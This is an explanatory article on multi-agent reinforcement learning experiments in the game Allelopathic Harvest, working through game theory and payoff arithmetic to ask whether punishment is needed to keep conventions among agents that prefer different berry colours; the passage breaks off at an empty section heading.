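# Multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments on punishment among agents that prefer different norms

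## Conventions, norms and punishment among learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn at the same time, by trial and error, in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward. The subject interests engineers because self-driving cars and drones, both examples given in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), have to cope with one another. Since about 2020, a smaller line of work, much of it from the company DeepMind, has used the method to study questions closer to social science. The agents in these experiments move about a simulated world, gather food, and can hit one another with a beam that freezes, removes or fines the target. They do better when they all settle on the same convention, but some gain more from it than others. Some groups still settle on one, and some punish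 members who don't follow it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms in human societies persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular. It is hard to find out why, because nobody can run the same society once with punishment and once without. Experimenters can do this with simulated agents, so they can test whether a convention persists when some agents lose from it, and whether punishment keeps it in place.

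### Learning alone and learning together

Reinforcement learning with a single agent is a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's *policy*, and in these experiments a neural network computes it. Learning consists of a great many small changes to the network, which make an action more likely if good rewards tended to follow it. The target is the whole stream of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Researchers call this sum the discounted return:

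$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. An agent can therefore learn to do work that brings no immediate reward, such as planting, for the sake of a later meal, if the meal is large enough or comes soon enough.

Words like "prefer" and "dislike" are shorthand here for how the game rewards an agent. An agent prefers red berries if it gets more reward for eating red ones, whatever goes on inside it.

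With several agents the usual formal frame is the *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, used it to describe an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which berries ripen faster the more of them share one colour. A Markov game for $N$ agents consists of:

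- a set of states, where a state is a full description of the world at one moment (every agent's position, every berry's colour);
- an observation function, which gives each agent a partial view of the state;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function $T$, which takes the current state and everybody's actions together and gives the probability of each possible next state;
- a reward function for each agent, which may depend on what all the others do.

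Each agent receives its own reward, and one agent's gain need not be another's loss, so the same game allows both mutual benefit and conflict. The agents are not given the rules and must learn by acting that berries are food, that planting affects growth and that the beam is harmful.

In the experiments on conventions the agents mostly learn *independently*: each trains its own network on its own experience, with no shared rewards or parameters. This has an awkward consequence, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, spells out. What an agent's action leads to depends on what the others do at the same moment. If $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$, then from agent $i$'s side the world behaves like this (in the simple case where policies depend only on the current state):

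$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

The rules of the game, $T$, stay fixed, but the policies $\pi_j$ change whenever the other agents learn, and $T_i$ changes with them. Suppose an agent correctly learns early on that planting red berries is a waste of time because hardly any other agents plant red. If half the group plants red millions of steps later, this is no longer true. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment, so it can only discover the change through more trial and error.

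Agreement is hard to reach under these conditions because the agents cannot negotiate or observe one another's rewards. They can converge on one colour only through accumulated experience.

### Expecting others to conform and expecting them to mind

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from norms. In Bicchieri (2006), *The Rules We Live By*, a convention rests on *empirical expectations*, which are beliefs about what other people do. It also requires a coordination game, a situation in which each person does worse by being the only one to depart from what the others do. Her example is the hand signals of traders on an exchange floor. A trader who invents her own signals fails to trade, but nobody blames her.

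A person who follows a social norm expects others to conform and also believes that enough of them think she *ought* to conform. Bicchieri calls these latter beliefs *normative expectations*. They are enough for some people, but others conform only if they also believe that they may be punished for a breach. Expecting others to conform is not enough by itself because norms typically govern situations in which conforming goes against self-interest, such as dividing a cake fairly with nobody watching. If a selfish person expects everyone else to be fair, she has no more reason to be fair herself and may well be tempted to take the bigger slice.

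When departing from a convention harms bystanders, people start to mind, and the convention tends to become a norm. Bicchieri's example is driving on the correct side of the road. In the berry games, an agent that plants the wrong colour also harms others, because it slows down everyone's food supply.

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, writes that social norms "may not be enforced at all". She contrasts this view with the common understanding in the social sciences, where a norm is behaviour that a group approves or disapproves of and enforces by sanctions. Experimenters have mostly adopted the common understanding. For example, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, treat a social norm as a pattern of group behaviour supported by decentralised sanctioning. In what follows, a *convention*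 is the way of coordinating that a group has settled on from several possible ones, and a *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that the group backs by punishing those who depart from it. A *sanction* is an act by which one agent shows disapproval of another and makes the target worse off. In these games, sanctions are always punishments, and agents punish each other with a beam, which researchers call *zapping*.

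Bicchieri's vocabulary of expectations applies partly to simulated foragers. *The Rules We Live By* treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which need not be conscious and which a counterfactual can bring out, such as whether a habitually truthful man would go on telling the truth if he found that everyone around him lied. For people this is a thought experiment, but with artificial agents one can change how the others behave and watch what happens. Normative expectations, meaning beliefs that others think one ought to conform, have no clear counterpart in these agents, because an ordinary reinforcement learner registers only that certain acts tend to precede a zap.

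### What counts as wrong, and who makes it costly

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a normative social order as an equilibrium in which a community's shared evaluations of behaviour shape what its members do. Researchers who have applied this idea to machine learning distinguish a *classification scheme*, which sorts acts into punishable and not punishable, from an *enforcement scheme*, which penalises the punishable ones. Ordinary members can enforce the rules without police by refusing to trade, by ostracism or by retaliation, with each member deciding individually whether to act.

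Hadfield and Weingast's model has two buyers and a seller. The seller may cheat in any period, and each buyer has her own private view of what counts as cheating. A buyer can punish the seller only by boycotting for a period, and the seller is deterred only if both buyers boycott. They therefore need a public classification of cheating to coordinate their boycotts, and each must be willing to boycott when only the other has been cheated, which costs her money. She will do this only if the common classification forbids what she considers cheating often enough that she prefers it to no order at all.

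The condition protects losers only if their participation is essential to enforcement. In the model both buyers are essential, so the order has to suit both. But if a larger group can punish effectively without a given member, the argument does not guarantee that the order will suit her.

Experimenters can study classification and enforcement separately. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the environment mark agents that break a rule, so the population had only to learn to punish and to comply. Vinitsky and colleagues left the classification to the agents as well. In either design, agents will punish only if they gain something from it, such as the removal of a competitor, because sanctions usually disadvantage the punisher too, as *Normative Modules* (2024) points out. Even when zapping carries no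 penalty, an agent that spends time aiming at an offender has less time to eat.

### Two agreements, one of them worse for you

Game theorists have a standard example of people who want to agree but prefer different choices. Ann and Bob want to go to a concert together, but Ann would rather hear Bach and Bob would rather hear Stravinsky. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Bob goes to Bach | Bob goes to Stravinsky |
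|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

*The Rules We Live By* describes the same game with golf and opera. Both ways of meeting are *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices where no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose Ann and Bob have settled on Bach. Bob would prefer that they both switch to Stravinsky, but if he switches alone, his payoff falls from 1 to 0. Going to Bach is his *best reply*, the choice with the highest payoff for him given what Ann does, so nobody has to threaten him to make him go.

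The game has one more equilibrium, in which the players never settle on a convention. Each chooses at random, picking his or her own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only 4 times in 9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, so Bob would get more under the convention he likes less.

Whether that last comparison holds depends on what the alternative to a convention is worth. Suppose the two also have the option of an evening in which neither goes out, and that how much Bob enjoys it can vary.

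| Outcome | Ann | Bob, if he finds home dull | Bob, if he likes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both stay at home | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Under the Bach convention, the Bob who finds home dull is a *relative loser* because he would do better under the other convention but is still better off than with none. The Bob who likes home is an *absolute loser* because he would be better off with no convention. Köster, McKee and colleagues built their model so that every agent does better under any convention than under none, which makes the disappointed agents relative losers. Punishment can change this, because an agent that gets more berries under a convention may still end up worse off once the penalties from being zapped are subtracted.

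An absolute loser will not necessarily leave the convention. If staying home is worth 1.5 to Bob only when Ann stays home too, and nothing when he is there alone, he still goes to Bach. He would gladly see the convention abolished but cannot abolish it by himself. If staying home is worth 1.5 to him whatever Ann does, he stays home, and the convention collapses unless something reduces his payoff from staying home by more than 0.5. A fine of 1 is enough only if he expects to be fined more than half the time.

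In the two-person concert example, Bob's departure from the Bach convention destroys its whole benefit, for himself as well as for Ann. In a group of two dozen foragers, however, one agent that plants its own favourite colour barely reduces the harvest, and an agent that stops planting altogether can still eat what the others grow. So in a large group, even an agent that benefits less than others from a convention may gain by departing from it, and punishment may be needed to deter departures, unlike in the table.

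### Why a disliked convention might last

A population may settle on a colour that half of it likes less and stay there because of punishment, if some agents would gain by planting another colour were they not zapped for it. Or the convention may be every agent's best reply even without punishment, as in the concert game. Vinitsky and colleagues draw a related distinction between sanctions that create a new equilibrium by changing the payoffs and norms that select one of several existing equilibria. When a norm only selects an equilibrium, the group may have needed punishment to reach its convention but not to maintain it.

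A convention may also persist because the agents have not yet learned to abandon it. Köster and colleagues used *model-free* learners, which do not plan using a model of the world but store estimates of what their actions are worth and revise them gradually. If an outcome loses its value, a planner changes its behavior at once, whereas a model-free learner has to experience the bad outcome repeatedly. A convention can therefore outlast the reasons for following it. Köster and colleagues illustrate this with people who stay on a dominant social media app after it fills up with advertisements. The example is less clear than they suggest, because staying where one's friends are is also a best reply, and the behavior looks the same in both cases.

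Removing punishment could, in principle, distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter would copy a trained population, disable punishment in one of the two, and let both continue learning for a long time. This design is inferred from the definitions above and does not come from any of these papers.

| What sustains the convention | Copy that keeps punishment | Copy without punishment |
|---|---|---|
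| Punishment | Convention stays | Convention erodes |
| Best reply | Convention stays | Convention stays |
| Slow learning | Convention erodes | Convention erodes at about the same pace |

The agents must keep learning during the test. If the experimenter freezes the networks, old habits persist regardless of what originally sustained them, and the test is uninformative. A short run is nearly as bad, because the experimenter cannot tell a best reply from a habit that has not yet worn off. More than one explanation may also hold in the same population, since punishment may restrain the losers while the winners need no restraint. The losers should then be the first to deviate once the zapping stops, so the experimenter has to record which agents deviate as well as how many.

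The beam causes the most trouble because, as Vinitsky and colleagues note, agents also zap each other to compete for food. Switching it off removes the sanction but also lets rivals gather around the same berries without being zapped, which could change the harvest on its own. A cleaner test leaves the beam in place and removes only the extra zaps that agents receive for breaking the convention. Even then, the share of berries in the leading colour could fall either because dissenters are replanting or because all the agents have stopped working.

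## Who gains and who loses in Allelopathic Harvest

Whether a group needs punishment to keep a convention depends on what an agent could gain by breaking it. The published rules of Allelopathic Harvest are detailed enough to estimate this without training any agents. The game is named after allelopathy, in which one plant holds back the growth of others nearby. In the game, the more sites one colour of berry takes up, the more slowly the other colours ripen.

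### The rules

The agents move about a grid dotted with berry plants. Each episode, or full play of the game, begins with all the berries unripe and equal numbers of each colour. At each time step an agent can move, turn, fire a planting beam in one of the colours, or fire the zapping beam. It sees only a window of 11 by 11 cells, most of it ahead, so it never sees the whole field.

An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it. It earns a reward of 2 if the berry is its favourite colour and 1 otherwise, and the plant then becomes unripe again but keeps its colour. Agents cannot eat unripe berries, but they can replant them using a planting beam, which changes the colour of an unripe berry in front of the agent. Planting does not reduce an agent's reward directly, but it takes time that the agent could have spent eating.

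At each step, every unripe berry has a small chance of ripening, and that chance grows with the number of berries of the same colour in the entire field, wherever they are. Agents that like green berries therefore cannot make them ripen faster by keeping green plants close together.

When an agent plants, its avatar takes on the colour it planted. An agent that prefers green but plants red looks red, so the others can see what it has planted lately but not which colour it prefers. Vinitsky and colleagues added a rule that agents start out grey and may turn grey again when they eat, so a grey agent has probably not planted for a while. They made the chance of turning grey shrink as the field approaches a single colour, because a nearly uniform field leaves few berries to replant. Without this adjustment, agents kept recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free-riders.

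The zapping beam has a short range. In the original game, a hit removes the target for 200 steps, and the shooter must wait 200 steps before firing again. In the later versions, the first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points from its reward.

### Three versions of the game

Köster and colleagues introduced Allelopathic Harvest in 2020, and Vinitsky and colleagues simplified it for their study of agents that learn what the group punishes. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the version in Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing how trained agents perform with agents they did not train with.

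| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | Agapiou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Colours | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Berry sites | 685 | 384 | 348 |
| Usual tastes | Four equal groups; nobody prefers the fifth colour | 8 prefer red, 8 prefer green | 8 prefer red, 8 prefer green |
| Chance that a berry ripens in one step | Rises ever more steeply with the number of that colour | 0.0000025 × number of that colour | 0.000005 × number of that colour |
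| Effect of a zap | Removal | Freeze, then removal and a fine | Freeze, then removal and a fine |

The ripening rule changed most in later versions. In the original game, planting the last hundred sites in the leading colour speeds up ripening far more than planting the first hundred. Later versions make this relationship linear, which simplifies calculations. The exact curve in the original game is uncertain, because the formula in the paper's appendix gives probabilities above 1 even for the evenly mixed field at the start of an episode.

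The number of sites may also be wrong. Vinitsky and colleagues built their version in Melting Pot, so their 384 could be 348 with two digits swapped. If so, the rewards in the worked example below are about a fifth too high, but the thresholds stay the same because they depend only on each colour's share of the field.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of how far a group has got towards a single colour is the *monoculture fraction*, the share of all berry sites planted in the most common colour. If $n_k$ is the number of sites with colour $k$, then

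$$m = \frac{\max(n_1, \dots, n_K)}{n_1 + \dots + n_K}$$

It starts at 1/5 with five colours and at 1/3 with three, and it reaches 1 when the whole field has one colour, a state called a *monoculture*. An agent that eats but never plants has no effect on it.

Intermediate values of the monoculture fraction are hard to interpret. If eight agents prefer red, eight prefer green, and the fraction is one half, the agents may be partway to a red convention, with the other half of the field divided between green and blue. Or each group may have kept planting its preferred colour, leaving the field half red and half green.

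Köster and colleagues offer a definition of convention that can distinguish these cases. They assume that all agents are equally able to plant, and they calculate the mix of colours that would result if each agent pursued only its favourite. In this example, the field would be half red and half green, with no blue. The further the real mix is from that one, the more conventional the group's behaviour. Oddly, a group that has done nothing would also count as slightly conventional, because an untouched field, with a third of the sites in each colour, differs from half red and half green.

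### What each colour is worth to each agent

The payoffs in this part are calculated from Vinitsky and colleagues' rules, not taken from any of the papers. This assumes that agents eat every berry the moment it ripens and that all sixteen get an equal share of each colour.

Suppose $n$ sites have the same colour. Each of them ripens with a chance of $0.0000025\,n$ per step, and there are $n$ of them, so the average number of berries of that colour per step is

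$$n \times 0.0000025\,n = 0.0000025\,n^2$$

A colour's harvest grows with the square of its number of sites, so doubling the sites quadruples the harvest. If all 384 sites have one colour, the field produces about 369 berries per 1,000 steps, or 23 for each agent. If the three colours have 128 sites each, an agent gets only 2.56 berries of each colour per 1,000 steps. An agent that prefers green, for which green berries count double, then earns $2 \times 2.56 + 2.56 + 2.56$, or about 10.

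| Field | Reward per 1,000 steps, agent that prefers green | Reward per 1,000 steps, agent that prefers red |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal colours | 10 | 10 |
| Half red, half green | 17 | 17 |
| All red | 23 | 46 |
| All blue | 23 | 23 |
| All green | 46 | 23 |

An agent that prefers green earns half as much under a red convention as under a green one, but still more than twice what it gets from the untouched field and a third more than when each camp plants its own favourite. It loses only relative to a green convention. The documentation of *Allelopathic Harvest Open*, a port of the Melting Pot version to another software library, lists monocultures that favour one group "while starving the others" among the bad outcomes. On these figures, the others are short of their favourite berry but eat better than they would without a convention.

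The table has much the same structure as the concert game with Bach and Stravinsky, and Köster and colleagues point out that their model is strategically equivalent to that game when there are two groups and two colours. But foragers who fail to agree still eat, whereas Ann and Bob get nothing if they fail to meet, and this difference matters for the losers. The ripening rule determines how much the foragers eat when they fail to agree, and their preferences determine how much that failure matters to them.

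### When replanting pays

Take an all-red field again and let a share $x$ of its sites turn green. The *taste ratio* $t$ is the reward from an agent's favourite berry divided by the reward from any other, and it is 2 in most of the experiments. The reward per 1,000 steps of an agent that prefers green is then about

$$23\,\left[(1-x)^2 + t\,x^2\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the shrinking red harvest and the second from the growing green one. At first the red harvest shrinks much faster than the green one grows. With $t = 2$, the agent's reward falls from 23 to about 15 by the time a third of the field is green. Only then does it start to rise, and it gets back to 23 when the green share reaches

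$$x = \frac{2}{t+1}$$

which is two thirds at $t = 2$. An agent that likes green therefore gains from a move away from all red only if the move goes more than two thirds of the way.

If one agent uses its planting beam to turn a single red site green, the new plant will ripen about once in 400,000 steps because it is the only green one, and the remaining red plants will ripen slightly more slowly. The agent's own reward drops by about 0.12 per 1,000 steps, so it has no reason to replant the site. The whole group loses about 2.9 per 1,000 steps, which gives the other agents a reason to object, especially those that prefer red, who bear most of the loss.

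With a stronger taste, the loser's position gets worse. An agent that prefers green becomes an absolute loser, compared with a field split evenly between red and green, once

$$\frac{1+t}{4} > 1$$

that is, when $t$ is above 3. The left-hand side is its reward in the evenly split field as a multiple of its reward under all red. If the alternative to the convention is the untouched field with three equal colours, the taste ratio has to exceed 7. So Köster and colleagues' premise that everyone prefers any convention to none fits the usual taste ratio of 2, at least under equal sharing, but it would fail for agents with strong enough tastes. In the original game the limits should be higher, because a ripening chance that rises ever more steeply makes divided fields even less productive.

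Fines can have the same effect as strong tastes. A fine of 10 is large in this game because an agent that prefers green needs more than 400 steps in an all-red field to earn it back. One fine every 1,000 steps would cut its reward from 23 to 13, below the 17 it would get from an even split with no fines.

### The equilibrium theorem

Köster and colleagues prove a general result about fields that start with a single colour. They count a policy as cooperation if it keeps the monoculture fraction at 1, and as defection if it lowers that fraction. They assume that every agent but one cooperates and that the defector can reduce the average monoculture fraction by only a small amount, $\delta$.

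Write $F(m)$ for the chance that a berry ripens when its colour covers a share $m$ of the field. Köster and colleagues assume that $F$ curves upwards, so that each extra plant of a colour raises the chance by more than the one before. The single-colour field is then a Nash equilibrium as long as

$$t < \frac{F(1) - F(1-\delta)}{F(\delta)}$$

The numerator is the drop in the dominant colour's ripening chance, and the denominator is the ripening chance of the colour that the defector has planted. The numerator is larger because $F$ curves upwards. In an invented example where $F(m) = m^2$, the right-hand side is 19 if the defector can change a tenth of the field and 199 if it can change only a hundredth. A taste ratio of 2 is far below either number. An agent that prefers the dominant colour has even less reason to defect, because it would lose time planting and get less of its favourite.

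The condition does not carry over to the later versions as it stands. There $F$ is a straight line, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the condition becomes $t < 1$. No agent with a different favourite meets that. But the proof compares the ripening chances of single berries, whereas an agent's reward depends on the harvest, which is the chance multiplied by the number of plants. If one compares harvests instead, the condition for the straight-line rule is

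$$t < \frac{2}{\delta} - 1$$

This is the two-thirds threshold rearranged, and at $t = 2$ it holds comfortably for any small $\delta$. The conclusion still holds in the simpler games, although the published proof does not cover them.

The assumption that $\delta$ is small is more questionable. In Vinitsky and colleagues' version, an agent can plant once every three steps. If nobody undid its work, it could in principle turn two thirds of the field green with under 800 steps of planting, plus the time to walk between sites. Melting Pot episodes last 2,000 steps, so a lone agent can do a lot of damage if the rest of the group has stopped planting. $\delta$ is small only because the others replant what the agent changes, which they can do without zapping anyone. Discounting also protects the convention. The experimenters train the agents with a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 800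 steps away counts for less than a thousandth of the same reward now. An agent therefore has little reason to accept a poorer harvest while it turns the field green.

In a second theorem, Köster and colleagues argue that every single-colour field is *Pareto optimal* when the population contains at least two tastes. This means that no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Going from red to green helps the agents that prefer green but hurts those that prefer red, and going from a single colour to a mixture reduces the total harvest.

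This is true of colours that somebody prefers, but not of the others. In the table above, a change from all blue to all red doubles the reward of the agents that prefer red and leaves the other agents' rewards unchanged. All blue is therefore not Pareto optimal, and neither is the fifth colour in the original game, which nobody prefers. All blue is still an equilibrium, because no agent can gain by switching on its own. A group could therefore get stuck with a colour that none of its members likes best, even without a conflict of interest.

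### Keeping a convention and completing one

At the usual taste ratio, once a convention is complete, no punishment is needed to keep the minority from replanting, provided that agents share the harvest equally and no single agent can change much of the field. An agent that prefers green would lower its own reward by replanting, just as Bob would by going to Stravinsky alone. Free-riding isn't a problem either, because nobody needs to plant in a uniform field.

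Getting there takes work, and it invites free riding. Suppose a field is three quarters red and one quarter green, and an agent replants one green site in red. By the same arithmetic as before, the group gains about 1.4 per 1,000 steps. Of that gain, the planter receives 0.15 if it prefers red and 0.03 if it prefers green.

These gains are small compared with the reward an agent gives up while planting. An agent that prefers red earns about 0.027 per step in such a field, so with 1,000 steps left, one planting benefits it only if it gives up fewer than six steps of eating. An agent that prefers green benefits only if it gives up fewer than two. Discounting makes planting much less worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.99, the entire future counts only as much as the next 100 steps would without discounting, and the gain to the agent that prefers red shrinks to about 0.015. That is roughly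 half of what it earns in a single step, and planting takes at least one step.

Even the agents that would gain most from a red field would rather have others finish replanting it. This is the *free-rider problem*, in which agents enjoy a convention's benefits but leave the work of establishing it to others. In the experiments of Köster and colleagues, too, groups that had to replant a mixed field stopped well short of a single colour.

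A group also faces a *start-up problem*, in which nobody contributes because too few others do yet, or because the others back a different colour. If one camp turns green plants red while the other turns red plants green, both spend effort on planting and the field stays as it was. Punishing agents that stay idle or plant the wrong colour could help with either problem. Judging by these figures, punishment has more scope to help while the group is still building its convention than afterwards.

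### If agents do not share the harvest equally

Several simplifications in the payoff calculation are harmless. For example, it ignores the minimum of ten steps that Vinitsky and colleagues make each plant wait after an agent eats its berry, but a plant in an all-red field takes about 1,000 steps to ripen anyway. Ignoring the time that ripe berries hang before an agent finds them matters more. A ripe plant produces nothing new until an agent eats from it, and this delay loses the most berries where plants ripen fastest. Including it would somewhat reduce the advantage that the table shows for single-colour fields.

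The result depends most on the assumption of equal sharing. In practice, agents could harvest selectively, with those that prefer green eating green berries and those that prefer red eating red ones. If they did this perfectly in a field that is half red and half green, each agent would eat about 11.5 berries per 1,000 steps, all of its favourite colour, and earn 23. An agent that prefers green earns exactly the same amount when the whole field is red. The taste ratio above which that agent loses in absolute terms therefore falls from 3 to 2, the value that the experimenters normally use.

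An agent could also gain by defecting alone if it harvested selectively. In an all-red field, it could replant some sites in green, eat all the green berries itself and still take its sixteenth of the red harvest. It would break even with only 24 green sites out of 384. With 96, it would earn 59 per 1,000 steps, more than any agent gets in the table. Köster and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because they assume the defector has the same access to both colours.

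A private patch of green berries would be hard to keep, since every other agent earns a reward of at least 1 for eating a ripe one and would do so in passing. The owner would have to stay close and eat the berries first, or drive the others away with the beam.

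## How conventions form when tastes differ

Köster and colleagues trained agents in the original Allelopathic Harvest to test whether agents that start out knowing nothing can reach a convention. Calculated payoffs show only which conventions would be stable. The same 24 agents, each with its own network, played every episode together, and most runs lasted ten million steps. An episode takes 8,000 steps, far longer than a group that agrees needs to replant the field, so a group that agrees early benefits for the rest of the episode.

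The field returns to its original colours at the start of each episode, so a convention lasts across episodes only if the agents' networks have learned to produce it. The group has to establish it again through planting in every episode.

### Comparing the field with the agents' tastes

Köster and colleagues write their measure of conventionality as a distance:

$$C = \mathcal{M}(\Sigma_{\text{taste}}, \Sigma)$$

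Here $\Sigma$ lists the average share of the field each colour takes up, $\Sigma_{\text{taste}}$ lists the shares expected from the agents' tastes alone, and $\mathcal{M}$ is any measure of distance between two such lists. If all agents are equally able to plant, a colour's expected share is the share of agents that prefer it.

One population in the paper had 11 agents that preferred red and groups of 5, 4 and 4 that preferred three other colours, while nobody preferred the fifth colour. The expected shares of the five colours are 46, 21, 17, 17 and 0 per cent. The distances below are a worked example, not results from the paper. They use one common choice of $\mathcal{M}$, the share of sites that would have to change colour to turn one mix into the other.

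| Field | Distance from the expected mix |
|---|---|
| Everyone has planted its favourite | 0 |
| 58% red, the rest split evenly | 0.23 |
| Untouched, five equal colours | 0.27 |
| All red | 0.54 |
| All in the colour nobody prefers | 1 |

A complete red convention scores well above an untouched field, as it should. But a field that is 58 per cent red, about as far as these groups get, scores slightly below an untouched one. The score also rises when the winning colour has fewer supporters. The score is best read as a measure of how far a group has departed from its tastes, and readers still have to look at the colours to see whether the agents have agreed on anything. Köster and colleagues mostly do this, by plotting the share of each colour during training.

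The assumption of equal ability matters too. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a version of the game in which one group prefers red, the other prefers blue, and half the agents in each group can move only every other turn. Both groups are slowed equally, so the expected mix is still half red and half blue. If all the slow agents preferred blue, red would spread further without any agent giving up its preferred colour, and an observer who ignored the handicap would mistake red's lead for a convention.

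### Four starting points

Köster and colleagues varied the field's starting colours and the agents' tastes separately. The field began each episode either entirely yellow or with five colours in equal amounts. The agents either all preferred yellow or formed four groups of six, each with a different favourite colour.

| Field at the start | Tastes | What stands in the way | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
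| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Nothing | Most |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Nothing, but some gain more than others | Most |
| Five equal colours | All prefer yellow | Free-riding | Fewer |
| Five equal colours | Four equal groups | Free-riding, and disagreement over the colour | Fewest |

The mixed-taste group in the yellow field bears most directly on whether conventions need punishment. Eighteen of its 24 agents would have earned more in a field of another colour, but they soon learned to leave the field yellow, and the group ate as much as possible without planting or zapping. Köster and colleagues also mention, but do not plot, a run in which all the agents preferred red. Those agents did not establish red either, although each would have gained if the whole group had switched.

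So a convention persisted without punishment, although most or even all of its followers preferred another one. This agrees with the payoffs, since a lone agent that replants part of a uniform field lowers its own reward.

The experimenters supplied a new yellow field at the start of each episode, so the agents only had to learn not to spoil it and never had to build or repair it. The paper's list of conditions also gives the number of colours in the yellow fields as one. If that meant that agents could plant only yellow, the result would be trivial. But according to the text, the agents learned not to alter the field, which makes sense only if they could have altered it, so the number probably describes the starting field.

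When the field started with equal numbers of five colours, even agents with the same taste stopped planting yellow once the monoculture fraction reached about 0.58, although everyone would have eaten more in a fully yellow field. In a field of 685 sites, that is roughly 400 yellow plants, up from 137. If ripening follows the paper's cubic curve, a yellow berry at that point ripens at only about a fifth of its speed in a uniform field.

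Köster and colleagues interpret this as free-riding, which begins once ripe berries are so plentiful that an agent loses more by planting than it gains. They report that agents stop planting at this level whether or not they prefer the colour that is spreading.

Discounting could produce the same result, because an impatient agent might stop planting early even if it kept the whole benefit. To separate the two explanations, one could train a single agent on a small field of its own and see whether it stops at the same point.

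The group with four tastes did worse still. Its members planted a lot, but much of it undid other members' planting, and no colour became much more common than the rest. They also zapped more often than the agents that all preferred yellow. Köster and colleagues attributed the difference to the start-up problem.

### How much support a colour needs

Köster and colleagues tested how much support a convention needs by varying the size of the group that preferred yellow and dividing the remaining agents equally among red, green and blue. Below a certain group size, few agents contributed to the most common colour. Above it, contributions rose sharply to the level needed for a monoculture fraction of 0.58, where free-riding took over.

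Seven runs ended with high berry consumption, and yellow was widespread in all of them. But some runs with a large yellow group stayed in the poor state, so a large group seems to be necessary but not sufficient for high consumption. The number of berries eaten closely followed how much the agents planted whichever colour was already ahead.

Köster and colleagues infer from these results that the game has at least eleven stable states when there are five colours. In one, no colour is widespread. In five, a single colour covers a little over half the field, and in the other five it covers all of it. They call all eleven states conventions, including the one in which the groups are deadlocked. They found that groups could not reach the five complete monocultures from most of the starting conditions they tried, so for a group that has to do its own planting, a convention in practice means one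 colour covering a little over half the field.

How agents start out behaving can matter as much as how many prefer each behaviour. In *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014) simulated much simpler agents that choose between two behaviours and copy better-paid neighbours with the same taste. An agent gets a payoff $A$ for matching the agent it meets and $B$ for doing what it prefers. In one simulation, with $A = 1$ and $B = 0.5$, 80 per cent of the agents preferred the first behaviour, but only a quarter of them started out doing it, while nine tenths of the minority started with the behaviour they preferred. The minority's behaviour took over without any punishment.

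The majority in that simulation fares worse than the agents in the yellow field. A member of the majority earns 1 under the minority's convention. If everyone did what they preferred, it would match four out of five partners and earn an average of $0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$, so the convention leaves it worse off in absolute terms. But it would earn only 0.5 if it alone went back to its favourite, so it conforms without being punished, like the Bob who enjoys an evening at home only when Ann stays in too. These payoffs follow from Helbing and colleagues' rules, although the paper does not report them in this form.

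### Minorities that plant the majority's colour

Agents that dislike a convention can leave it alone with little effort. In longer training runs, Köster and colleagues looked at whether such agents would also plant its colour. They used the population of 11, 5, 4 and 4 described above and started each episode with equal amounts of five colours.

At first, each group planted its own favourite colour. Red spread because it had the most supporters, while green and yellow remained as secondary colours. Then the agents that preferred blue began to plant red. Those that preferred yellow later did the same, and yellow collapsed. Total planting fell throughout, which suggests that agents were overwriting one another's work less. Köster and colleagues plot one run in detail and report similar results from runs with other random starting networks.

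Agents that prefer blue can gain from planting red because of how berries ripen. Suppose that the published curve has the right shape, even though its scale cannot be right, and that all agents get an equal share of every harvest. A colour's harvest then grows with roughly the fourth power of its number of sites, and the gain from one more site grows with the third power. An agent with taste ratio $t$ does better by adding a site to the leading colour than to its favourite when

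$$\frac{n_{\text{leading}}}{n_{\text{favourite}}} > \sqrt[3]{t}$$

At the usual taste ratio of 2, an agent earns more by planting the leading colour than its favourite once the leading colour covers about 26 per cent more sites. If every agent in this population planted its favourite, red would cover more than twice as many sites as any other colour that an agent prefers. An agent that prefers blue would then already earn more by planting red, even without being threatened.

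If this calculation is roughly right, the minorities took a long time to learn what suited them. This is unsurprising for model-free learners, because each was learning alongside 23 others whose behaviour was also changing.

The calculation also helps explain why four equal groups get stuck. No group's favourite colour gets 26 per cent ahead, so each agent has reason to keep to its own. Köster and colleagues also tested agents that got the same reward for every colour. Any lead gives these agents a reason to switch, and they settled much more clearly on one colour and ate more.

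### Strong tastes and bright berries

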